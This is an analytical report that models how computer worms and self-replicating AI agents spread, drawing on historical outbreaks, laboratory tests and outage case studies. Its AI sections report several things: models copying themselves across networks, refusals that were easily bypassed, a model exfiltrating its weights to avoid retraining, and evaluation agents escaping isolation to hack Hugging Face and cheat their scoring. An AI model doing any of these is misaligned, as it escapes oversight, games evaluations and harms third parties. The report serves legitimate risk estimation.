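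These shares are far above those that the insurance market Lloyd's assumed in a 2019 set of worm scenarios. Lloyd's used an upper limit of about 40% inside a company, with 10% to 20% in most sectors. The reported cases show that a worm can exceed 40%, but they are a poor guide to the average because journalists and investigators write about the companies hit hardest. An estimate could reasonably use roughly the Lloyd's range for a typical company and 90% for a badly affected one.

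A package worm spreads through permissions. When a programmer installs an infected package, the worm looks for credentials that allow that person to publish packages, then adds itself to those packages. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports the security firm Sygnia's findings that stolen credentials can open code repositories, cloud services and live systems without the worm crossing the network between them, so a map of cables and firewalls would miss those routes. The links also run one way, from a package to the people who install it, and a few packages have a very large number of installers. Security Boulevard quotes the security firm Wiz as finding some of the infected packages in roughly 27% of the cloud and code environments it examined.

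Most machines that install an infected package don't spread the worm further, because their users publish no packages. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 machines install an infected package during the 12 hours it stays available. Two of those machines belong to people who can publish, and each of them controls three other packages, so the reproduction number, counted in packages, is 2 × 3 = 6. If the registry removes the package after one hour, only about 83 machines install it, the reproduction number falls to 0.5, and the outbreak dies out. The worm can infect only packages that are connected through publishers' accounts, while the number of infected computers depends on how popular those packages are and how long they stay available.

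Reported speeds for Shai-Hulud do not give a doubling time. In November 2025, Wiz saw about 1,000 new repositories of stolen data every 30 minutes, and CyberScoop reported more than 26,000 exposed repositories in under 24 hours. At a steady 1,000 per half hour, 26,000 would take 13 hours, so both figures could be explained without exponential growth. The rate may also partly reflect how fast the software could create repositories. TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages* (2026) describes 639 versions of 323 packages appearing within one hour on 19 May 2026. Attackers who already held the right accounts could have published these in a batch, without the worm spreading from one account to another.

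### What ended the outbreaks

Slammer stopped spreading because it had almost nothing left to infect, though congestion had slowed it earlier. After about three minutes, its own traffic had filled so many connections that the number of infection attempts stopped rising, and some networks failed. Many sites began filtering the traffic within an hour, which relieved the networks but, as Moore, Paxson and colleagues stress, did not limit the number of infected hosts. Filtering was unusually easy because hardly any important service used the same type of traffic.

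People had more time to respond to the Morris worm. The first reports came at 9 p.m. on a Wednesday, programmers posted patches by late Thursday night, and most sites were clean by Friday evening. Many sites had also disconnected from the internet. GAO describes disconnecting as effective in the short run, but it cut those sites off from news about the fixes.

Patching had little effect on the day of the Code Red outbreak, although a patch had been available for three weeks, but it had more effect afterwards. Moore, Shannon and Brown tested 10,000 of the originally infected addresses each day. About 32% had the patch when the worm resumed on 1 August, and the share later rose to 64%. The first outbreak infected 359,000 hosts, and the second infected about 275,000 in its first day. If 32% of the original hosts were immune, about 244,000 would have remained vulnerable, so patching explains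 the drop reasonably well. By mid-August, owners had patched 66% of the infected machines in the United Kingdom but only 13% in China.

Code Red's author had programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of each month, and most infected hosts stopped around midnight UTC. New infections were already slowing, but the researchers believed that the worm would otherwise have infected more hosts. WannaCry had a kill switch that checked whether a certain web address existed and held back the worm's payload if it did. A researcher registered the address for a small fee. The outbreak could have gone on much longer if the address had not been registered, but some infected machines could not reach it and went on encrypting files.

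NotPetya's developers designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it spread to other countries. Shai-Hulud has kept returning. Sygnia found companies that had published infected packages and also used them internally, so restoring a cleaned system could start the infection again, as in the reinfection that the SIS model describes. Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*, reported that a known version of the worm had reappeared in four package releases after a 111-day gap.

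### What the record leaves out

The first version of the Code Red worm, released on 12 July 2001, gave every copy the same list of addresses to try. Infected hosts kept contacting machines that earlier ones had already tried, and the worm did little damage. A week later, someone released a version that differed only in that each copy generated its own list, and it infected 359,000 hosts. Without that second version, Code Red would probably be missing from the lists of past outbreaks that analysts now use.

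Those lists include only successful worms. Halstead and Righetti draw on a dataset by Tom Johansmeyer that includes 17 worms from 1999 to 2017. To qualify, an attack needed a significant number of victim companies and a public claim of more than $800 million in damage. The average reach of these worms is not the average for all released worms, many of which presumably died out early. Multiplying the chance of a release by the average reach in this dataset will therefore give too high an estimate, unless "release" covers only worms that go on to succeed.

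Past outbreaks can also make an estimate too low. A stop date limited Code Red, a kill switch limited WannaCry, and a deliberate focus on one country limited NotPetya. The author of a future worm might include none of these. Halstead and Righetti cite a claim by the security company Kryptos Logic that WannaCry's kill switch prevented 14 to 16 million infections, but that figure counts reinfections of the same machines, so fewer hosts were saved. All About Industries' *New Worm Variant Compromises Thousands of NPM Packages and CI Environments* (2025) reports that the second version of the Shai-Hulud worm lacked flaws that had slowed the first. Halstead and Righetti expect that AI could reduce such errors.

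One worm can be a poor guide to the next. A forecast for Slammer based on Code Red, 18 months earlier, would have put the number of infected hosts about five times too high and the infection rate 260 times too low. A forecast based on Slammer would have predicted less than 1% of Conficker's actual reach. Across the dataset, reach runs from about 21,000 hosts for the email worm Mimail to 50 million for ILOVEYOU, a factor of more than 2,000. Past outbreaks alone therefore give a very wide range of estimates. Counting the hosts that one particular path could reach narrows that range far more than averaging past worms again would.

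The frequency of major worms is just as uncertain. Halstead and Righetti count two data-damaging worms since 2009 that caused at least $1 billion in losses, WannaCry and NotPetya, and estimate about a 13% chance of such a worm each year. With so few events, a standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about one every 66 years to one every two years. Even that wide interval assumes the two worms were independent. Both relied on attack tools that leaked from the US National Security Agency in April 2017 and appeared within about two months of the leak, and counting them as one event would halve the estimated rate.

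### From individual authors to states

Thirteen of the 17 worms in the dataset date from 1999 to 2004, and the other four are later. Halstead and Righetti describe the earlier period as one in which individual hackers regularly released worms, but their table supports this less firmly than their summary suggests. It attributes three of the 13 to low-skilled individuals with confidence and another five with a question mark. One came from a more capable group, and the other four have no known author. Attribution is clearer for two of the later worms, WannaCry (North Korea) and NotPetya (Russia).

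Better defences are a plausible reason for the change. Most of the early worms travelled by email, and email filters improved sharply from 2003. Microsoft began regular patching that year, and in 2004 it made automatic updates the default for Windows XP, which raised the share of users with current software from 5% to 90%. Newer monitoring tools can also detect a machine that contacts large numbers of others, as machines infected with Code Red and Slammer did. Writing a worm also became harder. ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks of work by one estimate, while Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya each took at least a person-year of state-level skill. Figures for how far worms spread before 2005 therefore need a large reduction before they can apply to a similar worm on today's office computers, but there are too few later cases to say how large.

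The package worms do not fit this trend. Email filters and Windows updates do little against a worm that arrives inside software the victim chose to install. Unit 42, the security research team at Palo Alto Networks, attributes two waves in May 2026 to a group called TeamPCP. It says the worm's source code is now public, so any competent attacker could repeat them. By October, *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) described such outbreaks as ordinary. The long gap between major worms after 2008 is therefore evidence only about worms that attack computers directly. A forecast that includes package worms needs a separate, much higher rate for them.

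## What tests of self-spreading AI agents show

The infection rate of an AI worm cannot be estimated from past outbreaks, because an AI worm works out a separate way into each host. This takes longer than repeating a fixed routine, as earlier worms did, and succeeds on different machines. The available figures come from laboratory tests, most of them from 2026, and from one real attack by hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI had launched for an evaluation. The test conditions mostly favoured the agents, so the results need some adjustment before they can be used in an epidemic model.

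### Seven days on a network of 33 hosts

Guan and colleagues reported that the worm infected an average of 20.4 out of 33 hosts across 15 runs on the same isolated network. Each run started from a single copy of the worm and lasted seven days without human help.

The worm identified the planted flaw in 82% of attempts and gained full control in 44%. Once it controlled a host, it launched a working copy 88% of the time, using copying software that the researchers had supplied because the model often made mistakes without it. In two thirds of the failed break-ins, the model had chosen a suitable approach but written faulty code. The worm used a small 2025 model that fits on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models. Guan and colleagues expect better models to make fewer of these coding errors.

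The worm made up for failures by retrying, since another copy could attack the same host and work out a different approach. It captured an average of 23.1 hosts with a 44% success rate, which implies about 52 attempts per run, or 1.6 per host. Two independent tries at every host would give a similar result, so the worm might have spread further in a longer run. But its growth slowed as the remaining hosts got harder, and later attempts would probably have succeeded less often.

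The number of infected hosts grew roughly linearly at first, reaching half the network after about five days. An epidemic model would predict exponential growth at that stage, so these seven-day runs don't give a usable doubling time. Growth may have been linear because all copies shared a fixed pool of GPUs that the researchers provided, so newly infected hosts added no computing power. The runs didn't test whether the worm could obtain its own computing power, but in a separate test by Guan and colleagues, it set up its language model on a captured GPU in 22 of 32 attempts.

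### Success on one prepared target

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research measured a success rate of 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 6% for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months before Opus 4.6. They counted a run as a success when the copied language model answered requests on the target.

| Model | What it copied | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy | Working copies in all runs, refusals included |
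|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Another model | 100% | 6% | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Another model | 100% | 16% | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Another model | 97% | 81% | 29 of 40 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 64% | 19% | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 58% | 33% | 16 of 59 |

The two middle columns exclude runs in which the model refused the task. They show that the whole improvement came in the steps after the break-in. Claude Opus 4 already took control of the target in all 36 runs, but it transferred the model's files in only eight and got a copy working in two. The rise from 6% to 81% therefore doesn't measure how much better AI has become at breaking into computers.

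The Claude models run on company servers and cannot transfer themselves, so they installed a Qwen model instead. Qwen models are open-weight, which means anyone can download and run them. They were the only models that copied themselves in this test. They also refused more often, and Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of the runs against the first target. Refusals could slow a worm because every new copy has to accept the task, but Air and colleagues found them inconsistent and easy to get around.

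A worm also needs its copies to make further copies. Air and colleagues tested this by starting new runs from machines that earlier copies had set up. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of these second-stage runs and 6% of third-stage runs, again excluding refusals. With one attempt per stage, a chain of three would succeed about once in 900 tries. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain in 2 hours 41 minutes, from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India. This shows a chain is possible, but the staged runs are a better guide to how often one would succeed.

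The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the component skills instead, such as obtaining computing power or keeping access to it. Air and colleagues cite its finding that success on these tasks rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. AISI does not claim that passing every component task means a model could replicate from start to finish. The tasks cover four areas, and if a model had an independent 60% chance of passing each, it would pass all four 13% of the time.

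All of these tests measured what models could do when researchers told them to replicate. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, but other researchers have provoked them under special conditions. In one study that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights (the files that make up the model) in 35% to 80% of trials after training on documents about its planned retraining, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. A model's tendency to replicate without being told to affects the chance that an outbreak starts without anyone intending it, but matters much less for a worm that a person releases on purpose.

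### Spreading over cheap devices

Most household devices and office computers cannot run the language models in these tests, which need GPUs. Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* whether a worm could do without GPUs. Their team at Anthropic split Gemma 4, a model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 Android TV boxes. Each box cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the model alone, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. The boxes could run the model together, but only slowly. In another test, a model with nine billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware.

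To test spreading, the researchers used eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer, which are small enough for cheap hardware, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them, so they could not yet spread by themselves. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, reached all eight machines in four of five trials.

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, with small self-copying systems possible soon afterwards. They suggest that such a worm might have a doubling time of days. Their tests did not produce one, so any estimate that uses this doubling time needs a wide range.

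### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so they could cheat it.

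One of the agents found working login details on 10 July, and by the following afternoon another was running its own code on a Hugging Face server. By early on 12 July, the agents had spread through much more of the company's systems and opened private database records and code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed, according to Hugging Face's figures in Fortune (2026).

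At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR does not know why, but suspects that an outside process shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to analyse the records. They warn that the AI probably made errors they did not catch.

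The incident is good evidence that agents can get deep into a real company's network without human direction. It doesn't show much about how a worm would spread, because OpenAI launched the agents and supplied their computing power. The figure of 700 is the number of agents that joined in, so it cannot be converted into a reproduction number. Participation rose quickly, from about 20% to over 90% of the agents using the message board. A graph of this rise looks rather like an epidemic curve, but it tracks agents' decisions to take part, not the creation of new copies. METR did not assess the full extent of the break-in, so there is no figure for how far the agents got.

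After one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server and another posted a working version, hundreds of others switched to the attack. This matters for a model of AI worms because epidemic models usually treat infection attempts as independent. When agents share discoveries, one success can make many later attempts more likely to succeed.

### Putting the results into an epidemic model

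More hosts should be vulnerable to an AI worm than to a worm with one fixed method. Guan and colleagues' worm did about equally well against documented software flaws and against general weaknesses such as poor configuration. On three further hosts, it used published information to attack flaws that had become public only after its model's training ended, and succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts. The number of vulnerable hosts, N, may therefore grow during an outbreak as people announce new flaws.

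None of these tests measures N on a real network. Guan and colleagues planted at least one flaw on every host, so their 62% is a share of vulnerable hosts. If only 10% of a company's computers had a flaw the worm could use, the same success rate would let it reach about 6% of all the company's computers. It would also spread more slowly, because it would spend much of its time trying computers it could not enter.

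The reproduction number is the number of hosts a copy tries before somebody removes it, multiplied by the share of those hosts that are suitable and by the success rate on suitable hosts. Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. In an invented example, a copy makes one attempt per hour for ten days, or 240 attempts, and succeeds on 6% of suitable hosts. If every host it tries is suitable, it produces about 14 new copies. If only one in 100 is suitable, it produces 0.14 and the outbreak dies out. The estimate depends far more on the share of suitable hosts than on whether the success rate is 6% or 19%.

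AI worms have so far been slow compared with the fastest past worms. Guan and colleagues' worm reached an average of 5.1 generations in seven days, or about 1.4 days per generation along the longest chain. It spent most of that time making hundreds of requests to the language model for each target. A worm that doubled every three days, which is within the range Zhou and Freeman suggest, would take about 40 days to spread from one host to 10,000, whereas Slammer infected more than 10,000 within minutes.

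Slow growth leaves more time for repair. A worm that doubles every three days without any repair has an infection rate of 0.23 per day, so it can keep growing only if hosts stay infected for more than 4.3 days on average. If owners took ten days to clean each host, R0 would be 2.3. An infection could last for months on a TV box that nobody monitors, so even a slow worm might have a high R0 among such devices.

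Computing power can also limit growth. In Guan and colleagues' design, copies on ordinary hosts send their requests to infected hosts that have GPUs. Five of the 33 hosts, or 15%, had GPUs. If each captured GPU provided enough computing power for one new infection per day, and 15% of newly infected hosts had a GPU, the outbreak would double every 4.6 days. If only 1% had one, it would double every 69 days. If every host could run the model itself and infect one new host per day, the outbreak would double every 17 hours. Zhou and Freeman's work on cheap devices therefore matters for an estimate, although the slow speed of such devices would offset part of the gain.

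Retries give the worm several chances at each host, which mostly affects how many hosts it eventually infects. It infects the easiest hosts first, so growth can slow earlier than a model with a constant infection rate would predict. Success rates may also rise or fall from one generation to the next, and a forecast should probably allow for both. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at setting up a language model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. In Air and colleagues' tests, the success rate fell from 19% to 9% to 6%, though each stage used a different target.

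Guan and colleagues also note that surviving copies can infect a cleaned host again, which is another reason to use the reinfection (SIS) model.

### The dispute over practical limits

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, argued that Anthropic had built its experiment to succeed. According to Nolan, he objected that the test machines required no login, that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs, and that the instructions told the programs to spread. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds the criticism that the controlling model ran elsewhere. The missing login matters most for an estimate, because without one the test measured copying but not breaking in. The objection about the instructions is weaker, since anyone who released a worm on purpose would also tell it to spread. Zhou and Freeman themselves call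 the evaluations simplified and base their warning on how quickly small models are improving.

The other tests did include a break-in, but researchers had planted the weaknesses. Guan and colleagues reply that they chose theirs from public lists of common weaknesses and of flaws that attackers use. That makes each flaw realistic, but a network in which every host has one is still unusual. Air and colleagues concede that real web applications rarely expose login details as their targets did. They also gave the agent the target's address, and they largely agree with critics that finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs would probably be the main bottleneck outside a laboratory.

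File size is another practical limit. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, which would take at least 16 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, and about 13 hours over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. Such a transfer should be noticeable, as should the sudden heavy use of a GPU. Air and colleagues accept that detection is possible in principle, but they point out that large transfers are routine at organisations that work with AI, that copies varied in how they moved the files, and that a new copy can appear faster than staff can investigate the last one.

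Guan and colleagues' design avoids much of this traffic because copies on ordinary hosts do not carry the language model. But those copies have to keep contacting a host that has the model, and monitoring software could look for that pattern instead.

The most serious gap is probably the lack of defenders. Guan and colleagues' network had no antivirus software, active firewalls or monitoring, and every host could reach every other, a layout they call a worst case. They also made no attempt to conceal the worm, so it left traces that monitoring tools could recognise and that a real attacker might try to hide. Nobody has measured the net effect of these two omissions. Still, 62% of vulnerable hosts looks too high as a central estimate of a worm's reach in a well-monitored company network. Hugging Face detected and analysed its intrusion largely with its own AI, which suggests that defenders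 can speed up too.

In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts say it is too soon to panic. One of them, Casanova-Mazet, considers the speed of improvement the new finding. Air and colleagues published their results in May 2026, so today's best models would probably succeed more often than the ones they tested. Better models still face the limits on suitable hosts, except where they can run on cheaper hardware or exploit flaws that earlier models could not.

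### From laboratory rates to 95% infected

*AgentWorm* puts laboratory success rates straight into an epidemic model to project an outbreak among 40,000 AI agents that infect one another through messages and shared add-ons. It uses the reinfection model with five contacts per infected agent and a 5% reset rate per cycle, and it assumes any agent can meet any other. With the success rates measured for five language models, R0 is between 21 and 32, and the infection settles at 95% to 97% of all agents. The projection measures time in cycles rather than hours, so it gives no doubling time to compare with real repair times.

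The projection depends heavily on the assumption of uniform mixing. If the 40,000 agents instead belonged to closed groups of six, and each contacted only the other five in its group, the average number of contacts would still be five and the formula would still give an R0 of at least 21. But an outbreak that started in one group could never infect more than six agents, or 0.015% of the total. Real agents probably fall between these extremes, with regular contacts and some links between groups. Without a map of those links, the projection can't show whether an outbreak would reach nearly every agent or stay local.

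The projection also depends on the success rates. For the most resistant model, it uses 40%, the rate after several attempts. The first-attempt rate was 22%. The table applies the paper's formula to the 22% rate and to some lower, hypothetical rates.

| Contacts per cycle | Success per contact | R0 with 5% reset per cycle | Infected with 5% reset | Infected with 50% reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 21 | 95% | 37% |
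| 5 | 22% | 14 | 93% | 7% |
| 1 | 40% | 6.6 | 85% | Dies out |
| 5 | 4% | 3.6 | 72% | Dies out |
| 5 | 1% | 0.95 | Dies out | Dies out |

When operators rarely reset infected agents, the infected share barely changes until the success rate becomes very low. When they reset half of the infected agents per cycle, a success rate of 22% instead of 40% cuts the infected share from 37% to 7%. *AgentWorm* concludes that cleaning alone cannot prevent a large outbreak. By its formula, though, resetting more than two thirds of infected agents per cycle would end the outbreak in the most resistant case. Whether operators could work that fast depends on how long a cycle lasts.

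A 40% success rate could mean that every agent has a 40% chance of infection at each contact, or that 40% of agents always become infected and the rest never do. The model assumes the first, so an agent that escapes infection once may be infected the next time. A laboratory test that tried each agent once would find the same average in both cases. Early growth and R0 would also be the same, but in the second case the infection would settle at 38% of all agents instead of 95%. Testing the same agents repeatedly would show which description is closer.

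## From infected computers to interrupted services

A worm can stop a service by disabling the computers that run it, by blocking a shared network with its traffic, by prompting operators to shut equipment down as a precaution, or by causing a supplier to fail. In the last three cases, a site can lose service without having any infected machines. Outcomes range from an infection at a nuclear plant that interrupted nobody's electricity to a pipeline that stopped for five days even though investigators found no sign of an intruder in its control system.

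### Traffic that blocks a shared network

The Slammer worm entered the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio on 25 January 2003. It sent so much data across the site that the plant's computers could no longer communicate. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003), operators had lost a display of safety readings by 4:50 p.m. and the plant's process computer by 5:13 p.m. The display was out for 4 hours 50 minutes and the process computer for 6 hours 9 minutes. CBS News reported that operators use both systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents.

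No customer lost electricity, because the reactor had been offline since February 2002, when workers found a hole in its steel cap. The plant's control and protection functions kept working, and so did an analogue backup for the safety display, as OODA Loop (2003) noted. This was partly because US rules require safety-related systems to be isolated or to send data outwards only, as the regulator explained in *NRC Issues Information Notice on Potential of Nuclear Power Plant Network* (2003). A running reactor might therefore have kept generating. But its operators would have had fewer readings to work with, and the regulator says losing the two systems was a burden even with the reactor shut down.

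Recovery took hours rather than days because Slammer existed only in the server's memory and left no damaged files to restore. Staff shut the server down, which removed the worm, then patched the server and reconnected it.

Slammer also disrupted an emergency call centre near Seattle that served two police departments and at least 14 fire departments. According to news reports at the time, dispatchers worked with pen and paper for several hours.

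Infected hosts congest a network once their traffic and normal traffic together exceed its capacity. Suppose a site's network can carry 100 units of traffic, normal work needs 40, and each infected host adds 20. With three infected hosts, all the traffic gets through. With ten, only about two fifths does, and services can fail across the site, including on uninfected machines. Estimating the disruption from a worm that sends a lot of traffic therefore requires knowing the network's capacity as well as the number of infections. The AI worms tested so far spend most of their time working out how to enter each host, so they would probably cause less congestion than Slammer, apart from the traffic created by copying any large model files.

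### Disabled computers and working hospitals

The WannaCry worm locked staff out of their computers by encrypting files, and its effects are best documented in the English health service. Most of the service's hospitals belong to trusts, public bodies that may also run ambulances or community clinics. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending for Parliament, found in its *Investigation* (2017) that the worm had locked 34 of the 236 trusts out of devices. Another 46 trusts reported disruption but did not count as infected. The worm also infected 595 family doctors' practices, about 8% of the total.

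For every infected trust, about 1.4 others were disrupted without being infected. Some had shut down email and other systems on their own initiative because they had received no timely central advice. Others had disconnected from the national health network, or shared patient records with an infected trust that had switched its systems off. The ratio is approximate because some of the 46 had a few infected devices that they did not report, and other trusts may not have reported their problems at all.

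Emergency care mostly continued. Of the 25 infected trusts that ran acute hospitals, 20 treated urgent patients throughout the weekend, and five diverted ambulances. Four days after the attack, two hospitals were still diverting patients. Staff recorded information on paper and messaged each other on their own phones. The national patient databases and email system were not infected. NHS England, which led the response, closed the incident after a week. *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018) reports that technicians had by then restored all the doctors' practices that had been infected, 95% of them within five days.

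Counting infected equipment understates how much WannaCry disrupted hospitals. The National Audit Office reports that the attack infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, 1% of the total, but that figure excludes machines that staff disconnected to protect them. It also excludes some scanners that worked normally while doctors elsewhere in the hospital could not open the images.

The most quoted measure of WannaCry's disruption to the NHS is 19,494 cancelled appointments. NHS England recorded 6,912 of these and estimated the rest, nearly two thirds of the total, from the usual ratio of follow-up appointments to first ones. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) instead used hospital records to compare infected trusts with uninfected ones. Admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6% during the week of the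 attack, with emergency admissions down 4% and planned ones down 9%. Infected hospitals also cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments than expected.

These hospitals admitted about 2,900 fewer patients than expected. The worm had locked 14% of trusts out of devices, but the drop was about 1% of all hospital admissions in England that week, too small for Ghafur and colleagues to detect in the national total. They also found no difference in deaths in emergency departments, though they call mortality a crude measure of harm. Hospitals cancelled urgent appointments for possible cancer for at least 139 patients, and the study could not show whether the delay affected their health.

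Ghafur and colleagues valued the lost hospital activity at £5.9 million and calculated that it would have reached £35 million if WannaCry had infected every trust. The £35 million figure scales up the average loss per trust and is probably too low, because diverting ambulances works only while nearby hospitals can still take patients. Ghafur and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how the system would have coped with a much larger attack.

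The cost of repair was probably larger than the cost of lost care. Ghafur and colleagues cite a government estimate of £19 million in lost output, £0.5 million for computer support during the attack and £73 million for restoring data and systems afterwards. Multiplying hours of outage by a price per hour would miss most of the total. The £19 million is uncertain because it was based on an expectation that the attack would disrupt 1% of all health services, rather than on observed activity.

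The shipping company Maersk kept most of its business going with far fewer working computers after NotPetya struck in June 2017. Its chairman told the World Economic Forum the following January that Maersk had reinstalled 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers in ten days, and that volumes had fallen by only 20% in the meantime because employees did the work by hand. Ships could still sail, but some port terminals could not process containers. Maersk put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. The 20% figure deserves less weight than the hospital data because it comes from a speech by the company's chairman.

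### Shutting down as a precaution

Colonial Pipeline carries about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021, criminals encrypted its office computers with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays. The ransomware was not a worm, but the case is relevant to worms because the company itself chose to stop the pipeline. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown*, an operations supervisor ordered the shutdown in case the ransomware spread to the control system. A month later, investigators had found no evidence that it had spread there.

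The pipeline was down from Friday to the following Wednesday afternoon. The whole system had never stopped before, except for a couple of hours at the turn of the millennium. It normally moves about 100 million gallons a day, so the stoppage held back roughly 500 million gallons. Nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out of fuel, according to a senator in the record of a hearing on the attack (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). Some of the shortage came from panic buying rather than missing deliveries, so a model of pipes and cables alone would not have predicted all of it.

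Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, told the hearing that staff had run small parts of the pipeline by hand. They considered running the whole line that way but concluded that repairing the computers would be quicker. Many of the employees who knew how to run the line manually had retired or were about to. Workers kept the pipeline under pressure and read its gauges on site, which made the restart faster.

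Blount also said that Colonial had to restore certain office systems before it could restart safely. The company had stopped the pipeline as a precaution, but this dependence helps explain why it stayed down. Even if Colonial had proved on the first day that the control system was clean, it might not have been able to restart the pipeline. But it did not need all its computers back to do so. Seven finance systems were only returning to service in the week of the hearing, a month after the attack. An estimate of an outage's length based on the time needed to clean every infected machine can therefore be much too long.

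The number of infected hosts is a poor predictor of whether an operator will shut down. Blount testified that even a 1% chance of an intruder in the control system justified stopping the pipeline. In purely financial terms, that makes sense if the intruder could do damage worth at least 100 times the cost of stopping. A worm that infected many companies' office computers at once could lead many operators to decide to shut down on the same day. Electricity companies would probably be slower to shut down, because switching off a grid immediately causes the harm they want to prevent, whereas a pipeline's customers can draw on stored fuel for a few days.

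Manufacturers have fewer reasons to keep running. Smart reports that Renault stopped production at several sites to keep WannaCry from spreading, while Nissan halted a British plant after an infection. Jaguar Land Rover's stoppage in 2025 lasted far longer. The carmaker shut down its own systems after an attack at the end of August, and its factories stood still for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses such incidents, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations, including many suppliers and dealers. The case shows that a range of recovery times based on Colonial and WannaCry would be too short, although this attack was not a worm either.

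### When common software fails everywhere

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed their Windows computers. Doan and Day (2024) reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* that it affected 8.5 million devices. That is about 37 times the usual count of hosts infected by WannaCry. No attacker was involved, so the incident shows the disruption that a failure of shared software can cause by itself.

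The effect on hospitals was much wider than the share of computers affected would suggest. *UCSD Study* (Gamble, 2025) summarises University of California San Diego research that found disruption at more than 750 US hospitals, 34% of those examined. The services that stopped responding included health records and medical images. The median outage lasted about five hours, and some lasted more than 48.

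An invented example shows how under 1% of computers can matter so much. Suppose 100 hospitals have 100 computers each, and reach is 1%, so 100 of the 10,000 computers fail. If each hospital loses one ordinary office computer, no service stops. If all 100 failures are in the same hospital, that hospital loses all its computers. If each hospital loses the one machine that runs its laboratory, all 100 hospitals lose their test results.

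The CrowdStrike incident cannot show how a worm would spread, because every machine received the update from CrowdStrike. It is also weak evidence of what would happen if a random 1% of computers failed. CrowdStrike sells mainly to organisations, so the failures were concentrated in places that provide services to other people. The same number of crashed home computers would have done much less harm.

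Recovery from a worm would probably take longer than recovery from the CrowdStrike outage. CrowdStrike knew what had gone wrong and quickly withdrew the update. The fault destroyed no files, and customers did not have to search for an intruder or worry that a repaired computer would fail again. Even so, technicians had to fix many machines by hand. Five hours is therefore better treated as a lower bound for a destructive worm than as a central estimate. The hospital figures also measure whether online services responded, not how much treatment hospitals postponed.

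### Numbers for an estimate

| Case | What stopped | How long | What kept working | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | Safety display, process computer | 5 to 6 hours | Control and protection systems, analogue backup | None; reactor already offline |
| Infected English hospitals, 2017 | Access to records and scans, some planned care | Up to a week | Most emergency care | 6% of admissions |
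| Maersk, 2017 | Office computers, some port terminals | 10 days | Ships, manual processing | About 20% of volume |
| Colonial, 2021 | Whole pipeline | 5 days | Small sections run by hand | Nearly all |
| US hospitals, CrowdStrike, 2024 | Online records and images | Median of 5 hours | No figure | No figure |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Car production | About 5 weeks | No figure | Nearly all |

Multiplying the share of output lost by the length of the outage makes these cases easier to compare. An infected English trust lost about 0.4 days' worth of admissions (6% of seven days), Maersk about two days' worth of cargo and Colonial about five days' worth of fuel deliveries. For a group of infected sites, the calculation is

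lost service = infected sites × share that lose service × share of output lost × days down

Suppose a worm infects 100 sites and half of them lose their computers for seven days. If manual work limits the loss to 6% of output, as in the hospitals, the total loss is 21 site-days of output. It rises to 70 site-days with a 20% loss, as at Maersk, and to 350 with no manual fallback. Disruption at uninfected sites would add to these totals.

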